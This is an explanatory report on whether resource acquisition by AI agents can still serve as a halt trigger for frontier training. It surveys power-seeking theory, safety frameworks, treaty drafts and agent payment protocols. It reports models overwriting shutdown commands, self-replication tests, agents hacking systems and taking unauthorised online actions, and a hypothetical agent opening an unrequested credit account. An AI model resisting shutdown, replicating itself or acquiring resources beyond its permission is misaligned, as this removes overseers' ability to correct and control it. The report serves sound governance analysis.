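# Keeping AI halt triggers informative as agents gain payments, credentials and system access

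## Why acquiring resources was treated as a warning sign

A halt trigger is a condition that, once met, obliges the parties to an agreement, such as states or AI companies, to stop specified AI training. One candidate condition is resource acquisition, meaning that an AI system gains money, accounts, credentials, computing power or system access. A similar condition appears in the red lines that scientists agreed on in 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The case for watching resources is an argument, nearly two decades old, that AI systems with very different goals would all find the same resources useful. Since 2024, however, companies have sold AI agents that receive many of these resources with their users' consent. Anyone who drafts or maintains a trigger now has to decide which acquisitions should still count.

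### One purchase

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act, often many times in a row, without a person directing each action. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes how a language model becomes an agent. A user states an objective in ordinary words, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and updates it as results come back.

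Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy a toner cartridge by Friday for no more than $60. The manager is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent chooses a shop and pays with a card number that the bank issued for this purchase. The bank's record of what the manager allowed (one cartridge, up to $60, until Friday) is the permission, meaning a grant that lets an agent use a resource within any limits on amount, purpose or time. The agent has acquired a resource, because the card number lets it spend $60 that it could not spend before, but nobody would call that dangerous.

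Now suppose the shop takes ten per cent off for customers who open a credit account, and the agent opens one in the office's name. The manager might well have agreed, but the agent didn't ask. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says an agent should infer helpful steps, "but it should not invent new authority", as this one did. The survey acknowledges that this rule is hard to apply, because useful tasks often require an agent to interpret vague instructions. It recommends access that is narrow, temporary, auditable and revocable, and a request for confirmation before any high-impact step. The request should describe the real effect, as in "Open a credit account in the office's name?" rather than just "continue?"

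Power-seeking means gaining resources or influence beyond what the agent's task and principal call for. The credit account is at most a trivial case, but it would be serious if an agent copied the card number to its own server for later use.

### What a trigger has to do

Halting frontier training leaves computing centres idle, delays products, and may let competitors outside the agreement catch up, so the condition that triggers a halt has to be observable and hard to dispute. Inspectors can read a bank statement or an access log, but even specialists cannot reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings. The developer who would have to stop also has a strong incentive to argue that the event never happened or does not count. It is harder to dispute that an agent opened a bank account than that it showed signs of ambition.

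The event should also happen early enough to act on. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards. A trigger that fires once an agent already runs its own data centres would be accurate but too late to help. Finally, the event should be rare when nothing is wrong. Each false alarm wastes money and erodes goodwill, and after a couple of them, parties will be slow to stop again.

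These demands conflict because early signs tend to be ambiguous. An unexplained $60 appears sooner than an unexplained $60 million, but it has many more innocent explanations.

### Many goals, the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His recurring example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot's only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting more of both. Since nothing in its aim counts against crime, those subgoals can lead it to break into computers and rob banks. In *The Basic AI Drives in One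 Sentence* (2016), Omohundro says the same logic applies to almost any simple goal, apart from odd ones such as turning oneself off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, better technology and resources. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent uses. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to recheck that it had made exactly 32, as long as this didn't interfere with anything it valued more.

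Bostrom presents the thesis as a way to predict something about an agent's behaviour while knowing virtually nothing about its final goals. This appeals to people drafting triggers because an inspector can see an agent's accounts even when its goals are hidden. But Bostrom notes that an agent may find gaining resources not worth the effort if it has no easy way to do so or faces rivals of similar strength. The thesis also predicts only that an agent will pursue means such as resources, not which actions it will take to get them.

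Alexander Turner and colleagues later put the argument into mathematics, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They model an agent as moving between states of the world and collecting a reward in each. The power of a state *s* is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over the different rewards it might turn out to have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

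V\*(*s*) is the total reward that the best possible plan earns from *s* onward. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for being in *s*, because power concerns the future. E is the average over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

The theorem then works by counting ways to assign rewards. In a toy world with three final outcomes, an agent gets one outcome if it lets itself be switched off and can choose between the other two if it stays on. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. In four of the six, the agent must stay on to reach the best outcome, so most assignments favour staying on. Money has the same effect as staying on because it puts more outcomes within reach; the paper's own illustration is "money is power".

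### From useful to pursued

That theorem covers optimal policies, meaning those of agents that always find the best plan for their rewards. Turner and colleagues left its extension to learned, real-world policies for later work, and the main objection to this line of argument concerns that gap.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates Bostrom's claim that money and power would help with many goals from his claim that agents will pursue them. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that counting reward functions does not establish this, because the count provides little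 evidence about the values a particular agent acquired in training. For example, a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her does not have that preference by chance.

He also objects to the theorem's reliance on counting states. He imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in forever but never leave. By the theorem's logic, entering Dreamland would be optimal under most reward functions. Either Dreamland is an easy way to remove the danger, or a sensible agent would treat all its states as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

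Thorstad's evidence about actual language models is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused with sound moral reasons. A model's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of how it acts when given tools and a long task.

Two replies extend the mathematics towards trained systems. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement that the agent be optimal and find the same tendency in a broad class of "retargetable" decision procedures, roughly those that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar note that training rewards an agent only for what happens during training. They show, under stated assumptions, that the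 reward for being shut down can be swapped with the reward for some state the agent can revisit without changing any reward it received in training. The training rewards are therefore consistent both with agents that accept shutdown in a new situation and with agents that avoid it. Both results still count over possibilities, and Thorstad objects that learning does not draw from them evenly.

Tarsney takes a position between the two sides. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a larger set of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, and he proves that power in this sense is a convergent goal, which he calls a "non-trivial grain of truth". But he also proves that no such measure can rank every pair of situations. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect will mainly want to avoid the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless will want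 to make a few good ones more likely, and there is no general way to decide which of those abilities gives more power. The prediction that agents will seek power is firmest for those with a good chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from the thesis in a crowded world where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope for all of it.

A trigger requires only that a dangerous agent would usually have to acquire resources and that a harmless one seldom would. This is a weaker claim than the one these writers debate, that most agents seek power. Thorstad's objection bears mainly on how common dangerous agents are. If they are very rare, the trigger can still catch them, though a larger share of its alarms will be false. Tarsney's result is a bigger problem because a trigger has to fire early, on small acquisitions, where the theory predicts least.

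Tests on trained models have not settled the question either. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which models solving maths problems received an instruction to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when told not to. In *SysAdmin* (2026), an AI judge flagged power-seeking at an overall rate of 1.82% across the models and conditions tested. The judge could detect the behaviour, since it flagged all 40 control runs in which a model was told to acquire extra privileges. But human reviewers who checked 51 flagged cases considered 11 of them benign.

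### When agents held almost nothing

Acquisition nonetheless looked like a clear warning sign for years, less because of the theory than because AI systems usually had no resources of their own. Chess programs had no bank accounts. The first agents built on language models could browse, write and run code, but their users seldom gave them money or accounts in their own name. An inspector therefore did not need to decide how much was too much, since an agent with any money at all had presumably obtained it in a way that nobody intended. This made acquisition an early and rare sign that was easy to see and hard to explain away.

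The original argument did not distinguish permitted from unpermitted acquisition. Omohundro's list of ways a system might obtain resources from others ranges from trade to manipulation, theft and murder. If an agent needs computing power for a hidden purpose, a larger budget helps it equally whether it asks for the money or steals it, and asking is safer. Acquisition was suspicious because early agents had so few resources. Once principals routinely give agents budgets and passwords, an agent with $500 may be restocking an office or building a reserve, and an inspector cannot tell which from the balance alone.

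### Forgetting a standard and excusing a breach

People who watch a practice change slowly can lose their bearings in two different ways, and a trigger is exposed to both.

In a short 1995 essay for *Trends in Ecology and Evolution*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described shifting baselines, which are gradual changes in what people take as normal. Each generation of fisheries scientists measured losses from the fish stocks they saw at the start of their careers, so the accepted normal shrank with each generation and nobody noticed how much had gone. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* (2017), Pauly points out that American rules require depleted stocks to recover, but usually only to the level of the 1980s, when large foreign fleets had already overfished them. Records can also hide the change. According to Pauly, the UN's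 Food and Agriculture Organization corrected its global catch figures for missing data in the present but not in the past, which made a steep decline look like stability. He does not claim that there is one true baseline. He began his own reconstruction of catches in 1950 for practical reasons, and he calls any such choice ultimately arbitrary.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had advised against launching below 53°F because cold threatened the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets. It was 36°F at liftoff. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records and found that NASA had followed its decision procedures consistently. She had expected to find managers breaking rules, she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Engineers had seen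 O-ring damage after earlier flights and tried to fix it, but the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance*, published online by her publisher, University of Chicago Press, quotes an account that describes it as a drift in which things classified as "not okay" slowly become "okay".

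Pauly's scientists had lost their standard of comparison, whereas NASA's engineers knew that the seals were not performing as predicted but had come to accept it. A reviewer who has never worked with an agent that lacked a spending limit may compare this year's limit with last year's and see a small rise. Another reviewer may know that the rules forbid agents to open accounts unasked, but log the tenth case and let it pass because the first nine did no harm. A dated record of what agents could once do would help the first reviewer but do little for the second, who already has it.

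The comparison with fisheries is limited because nobody intended to deplete the sea, whereas a company that gives an agent a budget has usually decided to do so, often for good reasons. If a trigger treated every such decision as a loss of vigilance, it would soon halt training over routine office purchases. But a trigger that exempted every new practice as harmless could end up with nothing left to detect. Which error is more dangerous depends on what an acquisition proves once people routinely give agents resources, a question that hardly arose while agents had none.

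## Finding what the trigger wording compares against

The wording of a halt trigger often only implies what an inspector should compare an agent's resources with. A reader can find this reference point by working out what the text measures, what it compares the measurement with, and what the parties must do if the condition holds.

### Fixed, permission-based and norm-indexed triggers

A fixed trigger names an event, a capability or an amount that stays the same as practice changes, such as an agent holding more than $1,000. An agent meets a permission-based trigger when it exceeds its recorded permission, so the inspector needs to see what the principal allowed as well as the agent's balance. The level of a norm-indexed trigger, such as "ten times the usual spending limit for a purchasing agent", changes with the deployment norm, meaning what agents in ordinary commercial use commonly have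 permission to do at a given date.

The three triggers can produce different results for the same agent. Suppose most purchasing agents may spend up to $500, which puts the norm-indexed level at $5,000. If the office agent with the toner order spends $80 when its manager allowed $60, it meets only the permission-based trigger. If the manager then gives it $2,000 to replace the office printers, it meets only the fixed trigger. With an approved $6,000, it would meet both the fixed and norm-indexed triggers. But if the usual limit later doubled to $1,000, the norm-indexed level would rise to $10,000, and the same $6,000 would no longer meet that trigger, although neither the agent nor the trigger's wording had changed.

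A trigger's wording often shows its reference point. Numbers and named events suggest a fixed trigger, while "unauthorised" and "without approval" suggest a permission. "Excessive", "unusual" and "undue" compare an agent with what people consider normal, usually without specifying whose practice or which year. "Extensive" and "significant" are harder to classify because they look like plain descriptions of the agent but require readers to supply a scale, which they will probably base on the agents they know.

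### Two red lines from Beijing

Chinese and Western scientists issued the IDAIS red lines after meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. One clause of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* reads: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence."

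This clause applies to actions, so a model that could gain power but never tries to would not cross the line. An increase is "undue" only relative to some standard, and the signatories did not supply one. "Unduly" could mean "more than the principal allowed", which would make the clause permission-based, or "more than is safe", which would require someone to set a level. The most natural reading is probably "more than is usual or proper for such a system", which makes the clause depend on a norm. In March 2024, most readers might have thought an agent with its own payment card had too much power, but someone whose agent buys the groceries every week would probably disagree.

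The replication clause does specify its comparison. Under the clause, no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human ...", and this covers new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies. Explicit approval is a permission that an inspector can ask to see. But the clause restricts what a system is able to do, so a system could violate it before copying anything. It also requires both approval and assistance, so read literally, it would forbid an agent from being able to make a copy that a person had approved but not helped to make.

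Researchers at Fudan University tested models from Meta and Alibaba for self-replication. BGR reported that in ten trials the models produced working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of cases, and the paper's title said that frontier systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". The models did cross the line if it is defined by capability, but if it is defined by permission, the researchers' decision to set up the test could count as approval.

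The statement does not oblige anyone to act, whichever way it is read. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the scientists advocated a ban on developing systems that can replicate or seek power autonomously. Such a ban would be a kind of halt, but the scientists were proposing it to governments and had no authority to impose it.

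### Replication thresholds that companies dropped or downgraded

Companies have written more detailed thresholds into their frontier safety frameworks, their published policies for handling dangerous capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which describes the thresholds as capability levels that would "pose severe risk and require new mitigations". Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each began with a threshold for models that could operate or spread on their own, and later removed it or gave it less weight.

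Google DeepMind's threshold came closest to a trigger on resource acquisition. Version 1.0 of its framework, published on 17 May 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024), had an Autonomy domain with a threshold for models that could acquire resources by themselves and use them to keep additional copies running on rented hardware. The trigger was fixed and depended on capability, so a user's permission made no difference. Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), dropped that domain and dealt with misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers did not intend.

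Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt autonomously. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" on 15 October 2024. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more evaluation and faster preparation, but would no longer trigger the stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought these capabilities, at the levels first considered, called for the stronger safeguards. The current version of the policy has no replication threshold.

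OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as one of four main categories, partly because an autonomous model might acquire resources. The framework that replaced it in April 2025 kept part of that category as AI self-improvement. But *Updating our Preparedness Framework* put long-range autonomy and autonomous replication among the "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet think meet its criteria for full tracking. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) presented self-replication as one of several research categories that OpenAI was adding. That was accurate about the new list, but autonomy had moved down from its place in the 2023 framework.

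Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, because a threshold that requires costly safeguards without a matching danger produces false alarms. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the 2025 revision, rejects similar reasoning at OpenAI, objecting that the company treats autonomous replication as worrying only when someone can identify a specific harm that would follow. On this view, a developer that defends only against attacks it can describe in advance will miss others, most likely ones that involve autonomy. The disagreement is partly about whether a replication threshold is meant to mark a harm or to give early warning. Anthropic had grounds to relax the threshold if it marks a harm, but the lack of an identified harm is no reason to drop an early warning.

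### What the present thresholds measure

None of the main thresholds in the three frameworks now depends on an agent gaining money or accounts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains the closest thing to a resource threshold. It took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

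That threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets". The systems must also have a moderate capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge, enough that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems widely used inside major AI companies, which could influence how their successors are trained. Those companies would typically have given the systems their access, so under this wording access counts whether or not anyone granted it. But "extensive" has no scale, which leaves the threshold open to shifting baselines.

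If a system meets the threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make "a strong argument" that the system will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic itself plans to describe its systems' capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in regular Risk Reports.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) includes a threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model meets it if it can discover and use details of its setting and get around basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind must then assess the risk periodically and add safeguards if it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable. The threshold is a fixed level of capability, and a model could meet it without owning anything.

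Some thresholds compare current models with a stated baseline from the past. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need to recruit, and a footnote explains "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind measures the added harm from misuse against a baseline without generative AI. Under either wording, a new model does not look safer just because last year's model was nearly as dangerous.

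Whether Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met can depend on what progress is compared against. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at double its earlier pace, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified a difficult case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace stays constant. Progress is then much faster than it would be without the tools, but no faster than it was before. Anthropic chose to compare against the past, so this case does not meet the threshold.

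A framework can also set a fixed threshold but make the response to crossing it partly norm-indexed, so that it depends on current practice. When Google DeepMind decides whether its safeguards against misuse are sufficient, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, releasing another one adds little risk.

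### Which texts would stop training

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0 changed this commitment on 24 February 2026, though *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the update, points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

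Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that meet its threshold for automated research. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. The second commitment is norm-indexed because competitors' conduct determines what Anthropic must do. In other cases, the company says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

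Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards for external releases and, for risks from misalignment and automated research, for high-risk internal use. It says they are not a condition of "further development". It does require adequate security for a model's weights before development continues, so poor security could in principle hold up training, but a model's stealth or autonomy alone would not.

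OpenAI's framework comes closer to a halt trigger. At Critical, the higher of its two capability levels, the 2025 version calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary on that version, notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In the announcement, OpenAI called for stronger safeguards and anticipated a release.

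OpenAI had already stopped some training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for deployment. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said it slowed down because of early signs that Astra might reach Critical and because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

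The same document has a rule that resembles a permission-based trigger. If monitors detect a "likely violation of a critical security boundary", staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under a later, simpler rule, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if a monitor detects that a model has got online, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The fixed and permission-based readings of this rule coincide in a sealed environment, because no model there has permission to go online. Outside that environment, the same rule would stop any agent that went online, even if it had permission. Both rules pause only particular work at one company, not frontier training in general.

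Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had previously said that it would not need to pause if developers followed its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). In late November it went further and paused the general release of new advanced models. It also put off its next large training run until January 2027 (Radar Digital, 2026, *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit*). Management made these decisions, and Anthropic's chief executive still opposes a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legal speed limits instead.

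In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, training would stop whenever the evidence of safety was missing, without anyone first having to catch an agent doing something suspicious. OpenAI presents this as a practice it is working towards.

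The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter names loss of control as a risk that developers of the most advanced models must assess. The assessment covers a model's tendencies, including "power-seeking", and its access to tools and computing power. Each signatory compares the risk with acceptance criteria in its own framework and commits to continuing development only if it finds the risk acceptable. A signatory could therefore have to stop a training run under the Code, but no particular acquisition by a model obliges it to stop, and it can respond with better safeguards instead.

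### Halts by treaty

Treaty drafts would stop training most directly, but they generally don't require an agent to misbehave first. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The report proposes postponing AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. Its main tool is a limit on "the scale of AI training", in the words of MIRI's announcement. The draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

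This trigger is entirely fixed, because an inspector counts operations and compares the total with a number in the treaty, regardless of how many agents have bank accounts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had earlier proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, enforced through a cap on computing power and modelled partly on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. Neither draft requires anyone to interpret an agent's purchases, because the prohibition would apply to large training runs from the start.

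As of December 2026, no binding international halt trigger exists for resource acquisition or anything else. The treaty texts are still proposals, and *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its own draft as an illustrative example. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House that includes independent audits and protections against unintended system access (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). But the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026).

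### Wordings that ordinary agents could already meet

A drafter who borrows from these texts should expect the parties to argue over the wording. The agents in the table all do routine commercial work. The phrases from Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from longer thresholds, which such agents would not necessarily meet in full, and OpenAI's phrase is the name of a category it studies.

| Wording | Source | An ordinary agent that could fit it | What a drafter would have to settle |
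|---|---|---|---|
| "unduly increase its power and influence" | IDAIS | A purchasing agent opens a shop credit account to get a discount | Whether "unduly" means beyond the user's permission, beyond common practice or beyond a set amount |
| "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | IDAIS | A coding agent starts several copies of itself to divide up a job | Whether approval of the job covers the copies, and whether a person must also help |
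| "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities" | IDAIS | An agent sets up a second agent that runs on a newer model | Whether connecting an existing model to tools counts as creating a system |
| "extensive access to sensitive assets" | Anthropic | An office agent has logins for email, payroll and customer records | How much access is extensive, and by the standards of which year |
| "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting" | Google DeepMind | A coding agent reads a settings file to find out which tools it has | Which details matter for evading oversight |
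| "Long-range Autonomy" | OpenAI | A coding agent works through a long software task without supervision | How long an agent must work alone, and on what kind of task |

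## Recording what agents may spend

A trigger that refers to "unauthorised" acquisition works only if an inspector can find out what the principal authorised. Payments are a good place to start because shops and banks already keep records. They now have a commercial reason to record permissions too, because someone has to bear the cost when an agent buys the wrong thing. Some payment methods record exactly what a person agreed to, while others record only that money moved.

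### Approving one purchase

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025. It had asked more than 60 companies to help, according to American Banker's *What banks need to know about Google's AI agent protocol*. AP2 sets rules for the messages that pass between an agent, a shop and the companies that handle the payment. It relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Each mandate is signed with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether that key signed it and whether it has changed since.

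The original AP2 specification has three kinds of mandate. An Intent Mandate sets conditions for a purchase, a Cart Mandate fixes the items and the price, and a Payment Mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present. If the office manager orders the toner cartridge this way and stays at the desk, the purchase goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent repeats the request back to the manager, who confirms it.
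2. The shop puts together a cart with one cartridge at $54, delivery included, and signs it. The shop itself has to sign, not an AI agent working for it, and the signature commits the shop to the order.
3. The agent asks the manager's credentials provider, such as a digital wallet, which cards are available, and the manager chooses one.
4. The manager checks the final cart on a trusted screen and confirms the purchase. The manager's device signs the approval, typically with a key stored in its hardware.
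5. The credentials provider receives the Payment Mandate with the device's proof of approval, and gives the payment details to the shop's payment processor on request.
6. The bank approves the payment, refuses it or asks the manager for a further check. If the payment goes through, the processor sends out receipts.

The signed cart specifies the items, delivery address, amount and a single payment method, and the approval covers nothing else. The signed cart also helps settle disputes. Suppose the agent picks a cartridge for the wrong printer. If the manager approved that cart, the manager's signature shows it. If the agent bought the cartridge under an Intent Mandate, without the manager approving the cart, an adjudicator can compare the mandate with the cart and see the discrepancy. AP2 offers this only as guidance, since each payment network sets its own rules on who pays.

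### Approving conditions in advance

The 2025 specification described purchases made while the user is absent but left support for them to a later version. In its example, a user signs an Intent Mandate for two concert tickets near the stage, costing no more than $1,000, and the agent buys them when they go on sale. If three sets of seats fit the description, the merchant can ask the user to come back and choose, or sell the cheapest set.

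Version 0.2 of AP2 added these "Human Not Present" payments. Google released it on the day it announced, in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, that it was giving the protocol to the alliance, an industry association that creates open standards. The alliance's working groups are continuing the standardisation, so Google no longer decides alone what a mandate contains.

The new version has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate, which goes to the shop, covers what the agent may buy. A Payment Mandate, which goes to the credentials provider, the card network and the payment processor, covers how it may pay. Either can be open, containing the user's conditions, or closed, authorising one specific purchase. A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly. A user who won't be present for the purchase signs open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs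 the closed ones with its own key. The open mandates name that key, which ties the permission to one agent.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase. The open mandates last an hour and let the agent spend up to $200 at one shop on one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The agent signs for a pair at $199 within 20 seconds. The shop checks that the order matches the item and the shop in the open mandate. The credentials provider checks the payee and confirms that $199 is within the limit before it issues a payment token, which stands in for the card details. The payment processor then checks that the token belongs to this order.

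These checks have to run in ordinary deterministic code, not in a language model, because, as AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* states, "the Agent itself is a potential attacker" when a language model handles one side of the exchange. An agent also may not present another open mandate until it has received a refusal for the last one. This prevents it from approving several purchases with one permission.

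Users can set other limits as well. They can restrict which payment methods the agent uses and on what dates, allow repeated payments at intervals from a day to a year, and set a total budget. A budget is harder to enforce than a price limit because someone has to keep a running total. The payment passes only if

amount already spent + amount requested ≤ budget.

The version number in each mandate's type is useful to someone who maintains a trigger, because it will let an inspector in 2028 tell which rules a 2026 mandate followed.

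Mastercard developed a related standard, Verifiable Intent, with Google and contributed it to the alliance. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines what a user has authorised and Verifiable Intent proves it. Banks, card networks and merchants can check the proof without relying on one company's private logs. The designers had payment disputes in mind, but outside inspectors would want the same independence.

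### Gaps in the signed record

A valid signature proves that someone with the right key approved the record, but the key need not belong to the user. AP2 allows the company that supplies the agent to obtain the user's consent and then sign with its own key. A single company may also fill several or all of the protocol's five roles. These arrangements may be good enough for a dispute over a purchase, but they provide weaker evidence for a halt trigger, because the company with the key could be the developer that would have to stop training.

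The agent also drafts the conditions that the user signs. AP2 forbids using a language model in the trusted screen that displays them, which makes it harder for an agent to disguise what it is asking for. But a busy manager may approve a $5,000 budget when $500 would have been enough, and the permission then covers every purchase up to $5,000. Aurelie Guerrieri of DataDome, a fraud-protection company, told American Banker that verifying identity would not be enough and that businesses would have to assess an agent's intent, but a mandate contains no evidence of intent.

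An inspector would have to put the record together from several places. The shop has the Checkout Mandate, and the payment companies have the Payment Mandate. To protect the user's privacy, the agent shows each of them only the conditions they need to check. The specification does not say how long companies must keep mandates or how anyone retrieves them. The inspector would also have to check the units. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so 20000 means $200, but its documentation illustrates the same limit with 100.50 and gives a budget as 1000.00. A program that misread the units would be wrong by a factor of 100.

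Many purchases will have no mandate. Under the specification for the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that works with AP2, mandates apply only if both the business and the agent's platform list support for them.

### Approving every purchase in ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. It built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and offered it first through dots, its personal agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase.

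*OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the wallet handles purchases. The user adds a card once, then before each purchase reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and neither the business nor the agent sees the real card number.

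The substitute number deals with part of the danger in the toner example, where an agent might copy the office's card number for later use. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a set of technical rules for payment companies, goes further. Under these rules, the credential that a payment company returns to OpenAI works only within the limits of the purchase the user approved, so a stolen one would be worth very little.

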